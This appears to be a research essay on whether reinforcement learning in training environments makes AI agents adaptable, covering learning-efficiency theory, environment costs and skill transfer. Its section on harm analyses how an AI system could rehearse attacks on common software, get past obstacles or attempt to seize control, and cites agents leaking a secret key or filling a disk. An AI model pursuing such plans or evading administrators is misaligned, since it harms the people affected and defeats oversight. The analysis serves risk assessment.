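A few demonstrations may make a larger difference. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then added three rounds of 20 worked solutions from a teacher, for problems near the limit of what the model could solve, followed by reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models.

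Those experiments used mathematics problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues had suggested that interaction with an environment might let training go further. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a model that could search a small set of documents. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the original had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that training worked by shifting the model towards search strategies it already had.

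The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because improving the parts of a skill can enable a model to do the whole for the first time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities this way. The troubleshooting routine has five steps. A model that gets each one right 30% of the time completes all five about 0.2% of the time, and would look incapable in most tests. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time.

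Studies of what changes inside models are also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and present by the end. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied something closer to troubleshooting, a model's internal signal that a step has gone wrong. They planted arithmetic errors in a small model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers were about equally accurate throughout the model's training, while its accuracy on first attempts rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The earliest snapshot of the model came 200 steps into training, so the study would have missed anything it learned before then.

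Together, these results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable at what they can already do, and sometimes lets them do slightly more. They are weaker evidence about the leading models, because nearly all come from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, trained on a narrow range of tasks. None of them shows what training in thousands of varied environments would add.

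### A difference of kind or of degree

Adapting on the spot also means guessing at unfamiliar rules and testing those guesses. A good enough troubleshooting routine might therefore be the same thing as adapting on the spot, and the disagreement would then be about how good the routine gets.

AdA gives some support to this reading. Its ability to adapt grew with the size of the network, the length of its memory and the variety of its tasks, with no sign of a separate faculty that it either had or lacked. Even its failure on the tool task may have been a matter of degree. The people who solved that task had spent their lives using objects to move other objects, so their apparent adaptation was partly coverage by past experience. The same could be true of the package server. A model that has read about banks requiring two signatures on a large payment might guess that the server counts people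 by applying that familiar idea to a new setting.

The case for a difference of kind rests on producing the guess, the step that the routine leaves open. If a model has a 1% chance of thinking of the right explanation on each attempt, 256 independent attempts will find it 92% of the time, but no number of attempts will help if the chance is zero. If the difference is one of degree, failures would gradually become rarer as models get more attempts and more varied training, whereas a difference of kind would mean that models never get past some obstacles, however much of either they have.

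The results from AdA and the language-model experiments are consistent with a difference of degree when the unfamiliar rule is a new version or combination of known ones. They don't show what happens when the rule is of a new type, because nearly all of the test tasks came from the same worlds as the training tasks. But even a difference of degree can stop an agent in practice. For example, an agent that guesses right once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly fail if the system locks the account after five.

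## The view that adapting on the spot remains necessary

An agent that can make only a few wrong guesses has to learn a lot from each one. On the third view, agentic training doesn't make agents learn this efficiently, and adding environments only hides that failure. The theoretical basis for this view is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which the AI researcher François Chollet argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the system could handle anything else.

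Chollet's simplest example is a program that stores a huge table of situations, each with an action that works. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and takes the same action. More entries make it more skilled, and with enough of them it could master any video game that allows unlimited practice. But how far it generalizes depends only on how it measures similarity.

He saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

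### Levels of generalization

Chollet distinguishes four levels of generalization:

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations with no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that searches every position |
| Local | New cases from a familiar distribution | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Situations its makers couldn't foresee, within a wide category of tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
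| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

The coverage view depends on turning problems that require broad generalization into ones that require only local generalization. If a model has trained on expired logins in 500 programs, an expired login in another program is a new case from a familiar distribution. The package server's unwritten two-person rule is harder to cover in training, because somebody would first have to think of such a rule.

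Chollet therefore wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. He also describes general intelligence as a spectrum, which fits the idea that troubleshooting and adaptation on the spot differ in degree.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula, slightly simplified, is:

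intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected value of (generalization difficulty / (priors + experience))]

He measures information by the length of the shortest program that can do a job. The "solution" below is the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

- The tasks come from a chosen scope, such as everything a person could learn to do. A score means nothing without one.
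- Value is how much success at the task matters, and skill is the level of performance that counts as success.
- Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system already has before it starts on the task.
- Experience is the share that it receives while learning, counting only what is relevant and new to it. If a slow learner needs to see the same thing ten times, the repeats count as further experience.
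- Generalization difficulty is the share still missing from the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.
- The expected value covers the different courses of practice the system might go through. Courses that don't lead to success add nothing, so a system that learns the task only sometimes scores lower.

Suppose the solution for handling the package server is 1,000 bits long. One model starts with 100 of those bits and learns 300 more by experimenting, which leaves 600 to cover by generalizing. The ratio in the formula is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. A second model, trained on many similar servers, starts with 900 bits, learns 50 and has 50 left, so its ratio is 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. Both models install the package, but the first scores 28 times as high.

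Training on more environments before a model meets the server therefore makes the model more likely to succeed but lowers its measured intelligence on that task. Chollet intends this, because he wants to credit learning rather than preparation. But nobody can compute these lengths exactly, and he offers the definition as a guide for research, not as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning shows intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word.

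### Buying skill at a test of learning

Chollet built the first ARC puzzles to be a test that nobody could practise for. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and the test-taker has to work out the rule from a few example pairs.

Developers still found a way to practise for ARC's puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a model can write new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Doing this with millions of puzzles can reduce or even remove the need to adapt during the test. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two ARC benchmarks, by design or by accident. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which correctly used ARC's numbering of the colours although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC.

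The winning entry in the 2025 competition on the second benchmark used more than 100,000 generated puzzles and scored 24%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the top score a year later was 91%.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude from this period that current methods can reliably automate a type of task if the model's training text covers the subject well enough and something can check the answers. They consider the first condition strange, because people can reason well about subjects they know little about. They add that collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so automation will spread first to the problems that repay the cost.

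The rule partly supports the coverage view, since it implies that enough knowledge and checking will automate a task without new science. It also implies that models will do poorly where either is missing. The foundation designed its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, to test that limit with unfamiliar games, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in one of two set-ups. That result is some evidence that current models can adapt on the spot, but it isn't evidence that adapting is unnecessary.

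### What so much custom practice implies

Another argument starts from what AI companies spend their money on. Beren compares current models with expert systems because specialists still have to work out each skill first, though they now supply worked examples instead of rules. Beren also likens a current model to a child whose parents have drilled it since birth for one exam. Such a child will outscore one who grew up in the jungle, even if both have the same natural ability.

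Beren's main example compares two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 2. Their designs are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better, and Beren credits nearly all of the difference to training data that is more plentiful and closer to the tasks people test models on. Beren presents this as an impression from experience and proposes testing it by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design separately on 2022 and 2025 data, with the same amount of computation each time.

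Even if the experiment came out as Beren expects, it would show where past gains came from without showing what models cannot learn. A company whose model learned well on the job might still buy practice environments, because it could train a skill once and give it to every user. The need for so much custom data moved Beren only slightly towards expecting general AI later.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues from the same observation that if models will soon learn on the job, training them in advance to use Excel or a web browser is pointless, and if they won't, general AI is not close. He notes that people don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

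Patel accepts the reply that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is particular to one workplace. At a dinner he attended, a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this answer misses why human workers are valuable, which is that they can learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then the next small task, without anyone building a training pipeline for each.

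The comparison with people is complicated, because an office worker who learns a new program in an afternoon has usually spent years with menus, forms and error messages. The dilemma also leaves out a middle case, in which a model learns fairly well within a session but forgets everything afterwards.

One reader of the essay replied with a version of the pipeline argument, saying that a company with tens of thousands of copies collecting data might learn a job faster than a person does, even if each copy learns slowly. But the reader made an exception for learning to win a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

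### Work that cannot be replayed

Patel develops that exception into a general argument in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He starts by asking why models had improved so much more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website. Part of his answer is that developers need to be able to replay a task as well as check its result, with many attempts running at once from an identical starting point.

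A thousand agents can attempt the same coding task at once, each in its own copy of the container, but they can't all go through the same checkout on Amazon's real site because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build a copy of the site, though Patel describes this as slow and labour-intensive. He expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build accurate copies themselves, so rapid progress there would be consistent with his argument.

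He thinks this solution will be hard to apply to other kinds of work. Founding a business, winning a court case, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election all depend on how the outside world responds. Results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same events with one decision changed to see which decision mattered.

A real trial happens only once, so GRPO would have no other attempts to compare it with. A trainer could compare different trials, but then a win might be due to the evidence or the judge rather than the model's actions. Averaging out those differences takes many trials, and each is slow and expensive. A system that has to learn from a handful of cases needs to learn far more from each one, which is the efficiency that Chollet's definition measures.

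There are ways to reduce this problem. A model has read about thousands of trials and failed companies, and reinforcement learning could use mock trials or simulated markets. Patel himself suggests that future models might build simulations of their own work and practise in them. He cites EfficientZero, which played dozens of imagined Atari games for every step of the real one. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably have beaten a human novice given the same time. But he calls the idea speculative for real work, because the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

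The other possible solution is transfer. If practice on replayable tasks makes a model good at learning in general, it may not need to replay a trial or an election. Patel calls this an "open empirical question" and asks whether spending a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would produce a fully general intelligence within a single session. He is doubtful, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, remarked that models may do worse on texts longer than those they trained on. Patel reasons that if skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it is unlikely to carry over from office tasks to building a company. This evidence is weak, as he partly admits, because Amodei was explaining a specific technical problem with long inputs.

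### What Patel concedes

Later in the same essay, Patel accepts much of the troubleshooting view. He writes that training on checkable tasks is producing agents that can make sense of an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and keep going when they meet an obstacle. He expects such agents to be competent enough for real work, including projects unlike anything in their training.

Patel still thinks models lack a way to keep what they learn. Within a session, a model stores what it has read in a working memory that grows with every token. Patel says this memory grows by 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes. He doubts that anyone can fit months of experience at a company into such a memory, and argues that lasting lessons have to go into the weights, which current methods change only slowly.

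The concession matters more for obstacles than the remaining disagreement does. An agent that needs to get past an unfamiliar login system tonight doesn't have to remember the solution next month. Lasting memory matters more when a plan takes months, or when its later steps depend on understanding how a particular organisation works.

### From general intelligence to harm

In these works, Chollet and Patel ask what it would take for AI to match human intelligence or do human jobs. Neither argues that a system that can't do this would be harmless. Their arguments are reassuring only if serious harm requires the same ability, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

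Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system learned, but how dangerous the system is depends on what it can do. The second model in the package-server example scored far lower than the first but still installed the package. A model that had practised every step of a cyberattack would score close to zero on that task and could still carry out the attack. Chollet himself distinguishes high skill from high intelligence.

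The standards for general intelligence are also very demanding. The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Patel's standard requires AI to fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. An employee has to deal with whatever comes up that day, but a system trying to do harm needs only one plan that works. It can choose among targets and drop any plan that calls for a skill it lacks.

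A small amount of adaptation would also help such a system a lot. Suppose a run has 200 obstacles, each with an independent 99% chance of being familiar. Suppose also that the system always gets past familiar obstacles and that the run ends the first time it fails at an unfamiliar one. If it never gets past unfamiliar obstacles, it completes about 13% of runs. If it gets past half of them, it completes about 37%, and if it gets past nine in ten, about 82%. The ability that Patel concedes could therefore remove much of the protection, even if it falls well short of what he would call general intelligence.

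Other parts of the case do apply to harmful action. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is all that matters when the task stays as its designers specified. He says skill is not enough when a system must handle, without human help, situations its creators didn't plan for. A long, harmful course of action against people who respond to it would probably include such situations. Collecting experience can also be dangerous, and Chollet mentions limiting that risk as a separate kind of efficiency. An intruder who tests a guess on a live network may set off an alarm, so the trial and error that works in a training environment could end the attempt.

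Patel's test of whether a task can be replayed helps to identify which tasks an AI system could practise in advance. It could practise breaking into widely used software thousands of times on private copies, with an automatic check for success, and then need only a few attempts on the real target. It could not practise seizing control of a particular government that way, because the outcome depends on how particular people react to events that happen once. The need to adapt on the spot is therefore more reassuring about plans like seizing a government than about attacks on common software.

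## What the training environments contain and what they leave out

A model can practise on common software only if someone has built an environment around it. AI companies keep most of their environments private, but open collections of tasks, vendors' prices and a few interviews give a rough idea of what exists.

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, from July 2026, describes a large public collection. The company, which hosts open training environments, put 23 existing sets of tasks behind a single interface:

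| Domain | Tasks | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | about 198,000 | Fix a fault in a code repository so that hidden tests pass |
| Terminal use | about 28,600 | Solve a problem from the command line |
| Web search | about 137,600 | Answer a question that takes several searches |

The total of about 365,000 overstates the variety. About 83,500 of the software tasks come from one project, SWE-smith, which plants bugs in working repositories. Many tasks in the original sets are also broken. Prime Intellect checked several sets by confirming that each task's tests fail on the unchanged code and pass with the reference solution. After the checks and filters, 6,275 of 32,079 tasks remained in one set and 2,232 of 4,703 in another. A third set lost 56 tasks, mostly because their tests depended on the network or on timing. Such checks are another way trainers remove ordinary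 faults from training.

None of the 23 sets requires a model to operate a program through its screen. Companies buy environments for that from vendors. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 firms that sell environments of one type or another. Some environments copy websites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, and others copy Slack, Salesforce, Gmail, OneDrive or Discord. A vendor can also combine copies, so that a model writing code gets a Slack message halfway through asking for a different feature. OpenAI had bought hundreds of cloned sites by January 2026. Quality varies a lot, and a researcher at one laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that most people use AI to throw together a buggy website that is no use for training.

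Much less is public about security training. Prime Intellect's collection has no set devoted to it, so the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. The drop suggests that familiarity helped, although the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. But the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the first version and only 5.5% on the second, so the ability to exploit unfamiliar flaws grew much faster than the score on the first version.

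### What a billion dollars buys

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so training on all of them would cost another $1.2 billion.

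Cheaper tasks would mostly move the cost to computing. At $200 each, the same $1 billion buys five million tasks, but training on them at $2,400 of computing per task would cost $12 billion. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The $2,400 figure is uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), guessed that training on a hard coding task uses $10 to $1,000 of computing, which would lower the computing cost for 500,000 tasks to between $5 million and $500 million.

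The cloned applications add little to the total cost. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, so 500 of them cost about $10 million. A good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply prices by four or five.

Actual purchases may be well below $1 billion. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments from vendors, not counting what it builds itself. It also estimates that laboratories' spending might grow three- to fivefold into 2026.

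### Obstacles that are scarce or absent

Even a good copy of an application usually lacks some of the real one's obstacles, such as logging in. *WebHarbor* (2026) presents 153 cloned websites and compares them with three earlier sets of generated training sites. Two of the earlier sets never require the agent to log in, and the third does so only in part. *WebHarbor* fixes much of this, and about 32% of its 3,518 tasks involve an account. But many identity checks require more than a password. A bank may send a code to a phone or ask for a photograph of a passport, so practising for these checks would require a simulated phone and simulated documents as well as a copy of the site.

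Real websites also try to keep automated visitors out. When WebHarbor's developers ran Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks. Copies of websites normally have no such defences, so a model trained on them could complete thousands of purchases without ever being blocked. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, uses its own versions of 31 web services partly to avoid bot detection. Companies may also have legal reasons not to train models to get past the blocks. Barber and Denain note that Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

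The people in training environments mostly want the agent to succeed. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer returns an item and the agent must follow a written refund policy. Some trainers ignore episodes that failed because the simulated customer misbehaved. More realistic colleagues may be on the way. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato raised the money in October 2026 to build simulated jobs for AI agents. But working with co-operative colleagues does little to prepare an agent for a network administrator who notices what it is doing and cuts off its access.

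Irreversible loss is rare in training environments because training depends on resetting them. A model can delete a file it needs and fail the task, but the trainer then restores the starting state, which takes about seven seconds in WebHarbor. If the grader only marks success or failure, a model gets the same failing grade for emptying a company's bank account as for a typing error in an expense claim. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) says that training on real systems is often undesirable because of safety and privacy concerns and because some actions can't be undone.

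Graders also miss some of the harm agents cause while working. OSWorld 2.0 added separate checks for harmful side effects, which detected that an agent had uploaded a code repository with a secret access key still in it. Another agent noticed that about 398 MB of disk space remained, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk. A reward that depended only on the finished work would not have discouraged either mistake. One vendor, E.env, now advertises training environments based on financial markets that have no reset.

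Slow events are hard to include because a training run can't wait three weeks for a court or a supplier to reply. A simulator can skip the wait, but then someone has to invent the reply. Dwarkesh Patel raises this difficulty about work that nobody can replay. Shorter delays are easier to include. TrustList's *Reific* (2026) describes a start-up whose environments run on a clock and feed in data from wind farms, refineries and phones while the agent works. The company reports that training an open model in these environments raised the share of unseen tasks it solved completely from 25.6% to 39.5%.

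### Estimating what training has missed

None of this shows how often a model will meet something new. A standard statistical method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, can estimate that from the training record. Suppose a developer logs 10,000 obstacles that a model met in training and sorts them into kinds. The Good-Turing estimate is:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of encounters

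This works because an encounter whose kind appears only once in the log would have been new to a model trained on the other 9,999 encounters. The share of such encounters therefore estimates how often the next encounter will be new. With 800 such kinds in the log, the estimated missing mass is 800 / 10,000, or 8%.

If a run has 50 obstacles and each is independently new with probability 0.08, the chance of meeting at least one new kind is:

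1 − 0.92^50 ≈ 98%

At a missing mass of 0.1%, the chance is about 5%.

How much more training it takes to get from 8% to 0.1% depends on how common the rare kinds are. Suppose the frequency of the *k*th most common kind falls as 1/*k*². After *n* encounters, a model has probably met the kinds that it should have met at least once on average. Those are the kinds for which *n*/*k*² is above some fixed number, so the list of familiar kinds grows only with the square root of *n*. The total frequency of all the kinds beyond rank *K* is roughly proportional to 1/*K*. The missing mass therefore falls as 1/√*n*, and a hundred times as much data cuts it tenfold:

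| Obstacles met in training | Missing mass | Chance that a run with 50 obstacles meets a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 98% |
| 1 million | 0.8% | 33% |
| 100 million | 0.08% | 4% |

On this curve, reducing the missing mass from 8% to 0.1% takes 6,400 times as many encounters. If rare kinds make up a larger share of encounters than the curve assumes, the missing mass falls even more slowly. For example, if frequencies fall as 1/*k*^1.5, a hundred times as many encounters reduces it by a factor of only 4.6.

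At the prices above, $1 billion buys 500,000 tasks. If each contains five obstacles, that makes 2.5 million encounters. On the 1/*k*² curve, the missing mass would be about 0.5%, and 22% of runs with 50 obstacles would meet a new kind of obstacle. Cutting the missing mass tenfold again would take 50 million tasks, which would cost about $220 billion to buy and train on. Repeating the same tasks would be cheaper but would help much less, because the new attempts would mostly meet the same obstacles.

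This calculation rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that training samples obstacles from the same distribution as real operation. If trainers leave out bot detection altogether, it never appears in the log and so never counts among the kinds seen once. The estimate could then fall to 0.1% while bot detection still blocked more than a third of a model's tasks on live websites. The formula estimates how much more there is to find in environments like the ones already built. To estimate the missing mass in operation, a developer would need to log obstacles from real use and check which kinds training had included.

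The assumption can also make the estimate too pessimistic, because developers don't choose environments at random. Systems such as Agent-World create new tasks that target a model's weaknesses, so rare but important kinds of task may get far more practice than their frequency implies.

The second assumption is that a model always fails at an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. If it failed at only one in ten unfamiliar obstacles, the share of 50-obstacle runs ending in failure would fall from 98% to about 33%, as much as it would with a hundredfold increase in training data. But models also fail at familiar obstacles, which would raise the failure rate.

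### How fast the environments are improving

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in September 2025, thought that better training environments would sustain the existing trend in AI progress without producing a sudden jump. Some people expected a jump because they thought companies had so far trained on poor environments and would improve quickly once they had good ones. Greenblatt thought better environments had already driven much of the previous year's progress. The existing trend was fast enough that, extended for three years, it implied AI systems that could complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

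Greenblatt also guessed that it would be about three years before AI systems could build high-quality environments with little human help, and that they would help people build mediocre ones before then.

By early 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of building training tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline for coding tasks that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it, and the pipeline keeps a task only if the tests fail before the known fix and pass after it. About 21,300 tasks remain. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. By July, Prime Intellect was offering anyone about eight times that many software tasks, though not all had been checked.

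Copying websites has also become easier. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 builds a working copy from screenshots and refines it, although the result isn't identical to the original. In WebHarbor, coding agents wrote the sites while 57 volunteers guided them and checked their work. The collection took about five months, and each site went through an average of two or three rounds of human review lasting one to two hours each.

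In a pilot study of 26 sites, the developers found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow interactions in 14, so the review was necessary. This looks like the intermediate stage Greenblatt expected, in which AI systems do most of the building but people still find the faults. That stage came with little delay, however, and a few hours of review is much cheaper than $20,000 per site. If review becomes unnecessary as well, the $220 billion in the earlier calculation would fall substantially, though the computing cost of training would remain.

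### Whether cloned applications closed the gap

Computer use is a good test of the coverage view because companies have bought so many cloned applications to train it. The original OSWorld benchmark consists of short desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. gentic.news lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% on the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in September 2025. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best agent of any design 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld but 75.7% when intermediate steps were graded.

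Scores on OSWorld 2.0 started much lower. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which involves collecting receipts from email and a bank site, finding an employee's details in an old report, and reacting to a message that arrives partway through. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed.

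| Model or agent on OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Simular Sai, later in 2026 | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, later in 2026 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The two later results come from Steel.dev, which warns that Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that work without internet access, but no completion rate. Even allowing for these differences, the best agents improved a great deal within months, but they still often fail on long professional work. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 47.5%, on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, another test of such work.

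The results on OSWorld 2.0 give some idea of what agents had and hadn't learned from the cloned applications. Its developers found that the agents of June 2026 rarely had trouble with clicking, typing or coding. Instead, they dropped constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Some of these weaknesses may come from the length of the tasks, but some match what training leaves out. Only ten of the test's tasks change while the agent is working, and only six require it to consult the user, so the results provide little evidence about those situations.

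A more direct test is to train one model on cloned websites and another on live ones, then compare them on live websites. WebHarbor did this with a small open model, which it trained on 123 cloned websites. The comparison model, an agent called OpenWebRL, was trained from the same starting version on 704 live websites, with the same learning method and a similar number of tasks. The model trained on clones solved 81.2% of tasks on one live test, against 74.1% for OpenWebRL, and 70.4% against 67.0% on another. OpenWebRL's scores come from its own report, so changes to the live sites between the two sets of runs may account for part of the difference.

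*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports a similar result for apps. A model trained in synthetic copies had a success rate of 42.28% on real apps, 5.37 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. It also did better than a model trained on the real apps, which the developers attribute to noise in real-world training. A model can therefore learn to use the original from an imperfect copy. However, *Weblica* (2026) still finds a gap between synthesized sites and real ones, and four agents that WebHarbor's developers tested scored 4 to 19 points higher on cloned sites than on the live versions.

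The live scores, however, leave out trials that the websites blocked. If bot detection stops 38% of the tasks on the second test and the model solves 70.4% of the rest, it completes about 44% of all the tasks. Better copies of the pages would not raise that figure much unless they also included the blocks and gave the model a legitimate way to deal with them, such as asking the user to take over or buying from another shop.

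## Whether skills carry over to environments never trained on

A model can learn to use a website by practising on an imperfect copy of it, but it is harder to say how much that practice helps with a program that nobody copied. Researchers test this by training a model in some environments and then trying it in others, with no further training. The missing mass matters less if skills carry over widely, because the model could then get past many kinds of obstacle that its training left out.

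### One environment at a time

Xi and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained two small open models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, in one of five text-based environments at a time, then tested each trained model in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA the model answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft the model crafts Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid to find objects. The table shows the 7-billion-weight model's scores. Each row is a separately trained copy of the model, with its score in its own training environment in bold.

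| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

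Training the larger model in WebShop raised its score there by 57.9 points and its average score in the other four environments by 4.8. Across all five trained models, the average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere. The smaller model's average gains were similar, at 50.7 and 3.3 points. Skills carried over far better to harder tasks in the same environment than to other environments. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose by 60.1 points.

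The average is small, but some individual gains and losses were large. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 cases where a model moved to a new environment. The biggest gain, 18.5 points, came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. The biggest loss came from training in BabyAI, which cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

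ALFWorld was one of the hardest environments to transfer skills to. It responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so a model that doesn't know the right commands learns almost nothing from a wrong guess. This poses a difficulty for the troubleshooting view, because a routine that starts by reading the error gets little information from that message. SearchQA was also hard, and a model trained on ALFWorld's chores got stuck repeating nearly the same search.

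Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. It mostly kept its first skill. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.3 in WebShop, almost the same as before the TextCraft training, and 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly better than a model trained only there. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them together. This supports the coverage view, which needs companies to be able to add skills without erasing old ones. But training in all five leaves no unfamiliar environment in which to test the model.

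When a model is trained in two environments, one after the other, three remain for testing whether its skills carry over. Averaged over the 20 pairs in the published results, scores in those three were 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The second environment therefore added very little on average. The order of training sometimes mattered more. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than one trained in the opposite order.

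### Realism and other properties

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, compared how much training in each of four environments carries over to others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). One version of the study's 8-billion-weight model was first trained on expert demonstrations of SciWorld and its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. Reinforcement learning in any one environment then lowered this version's scores in the other three.

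The study therefore measures how well a model keeps its abilities more than how well it gains new ones. Training on SciWorld did the least damage, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Environments did less damage if they gave the model a lot of text at each step and required long plans. Realism was not the main factor. The model solved 13.0% of SciWorld's tasks after training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, but 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, whose household chores look much more like laboratory work.

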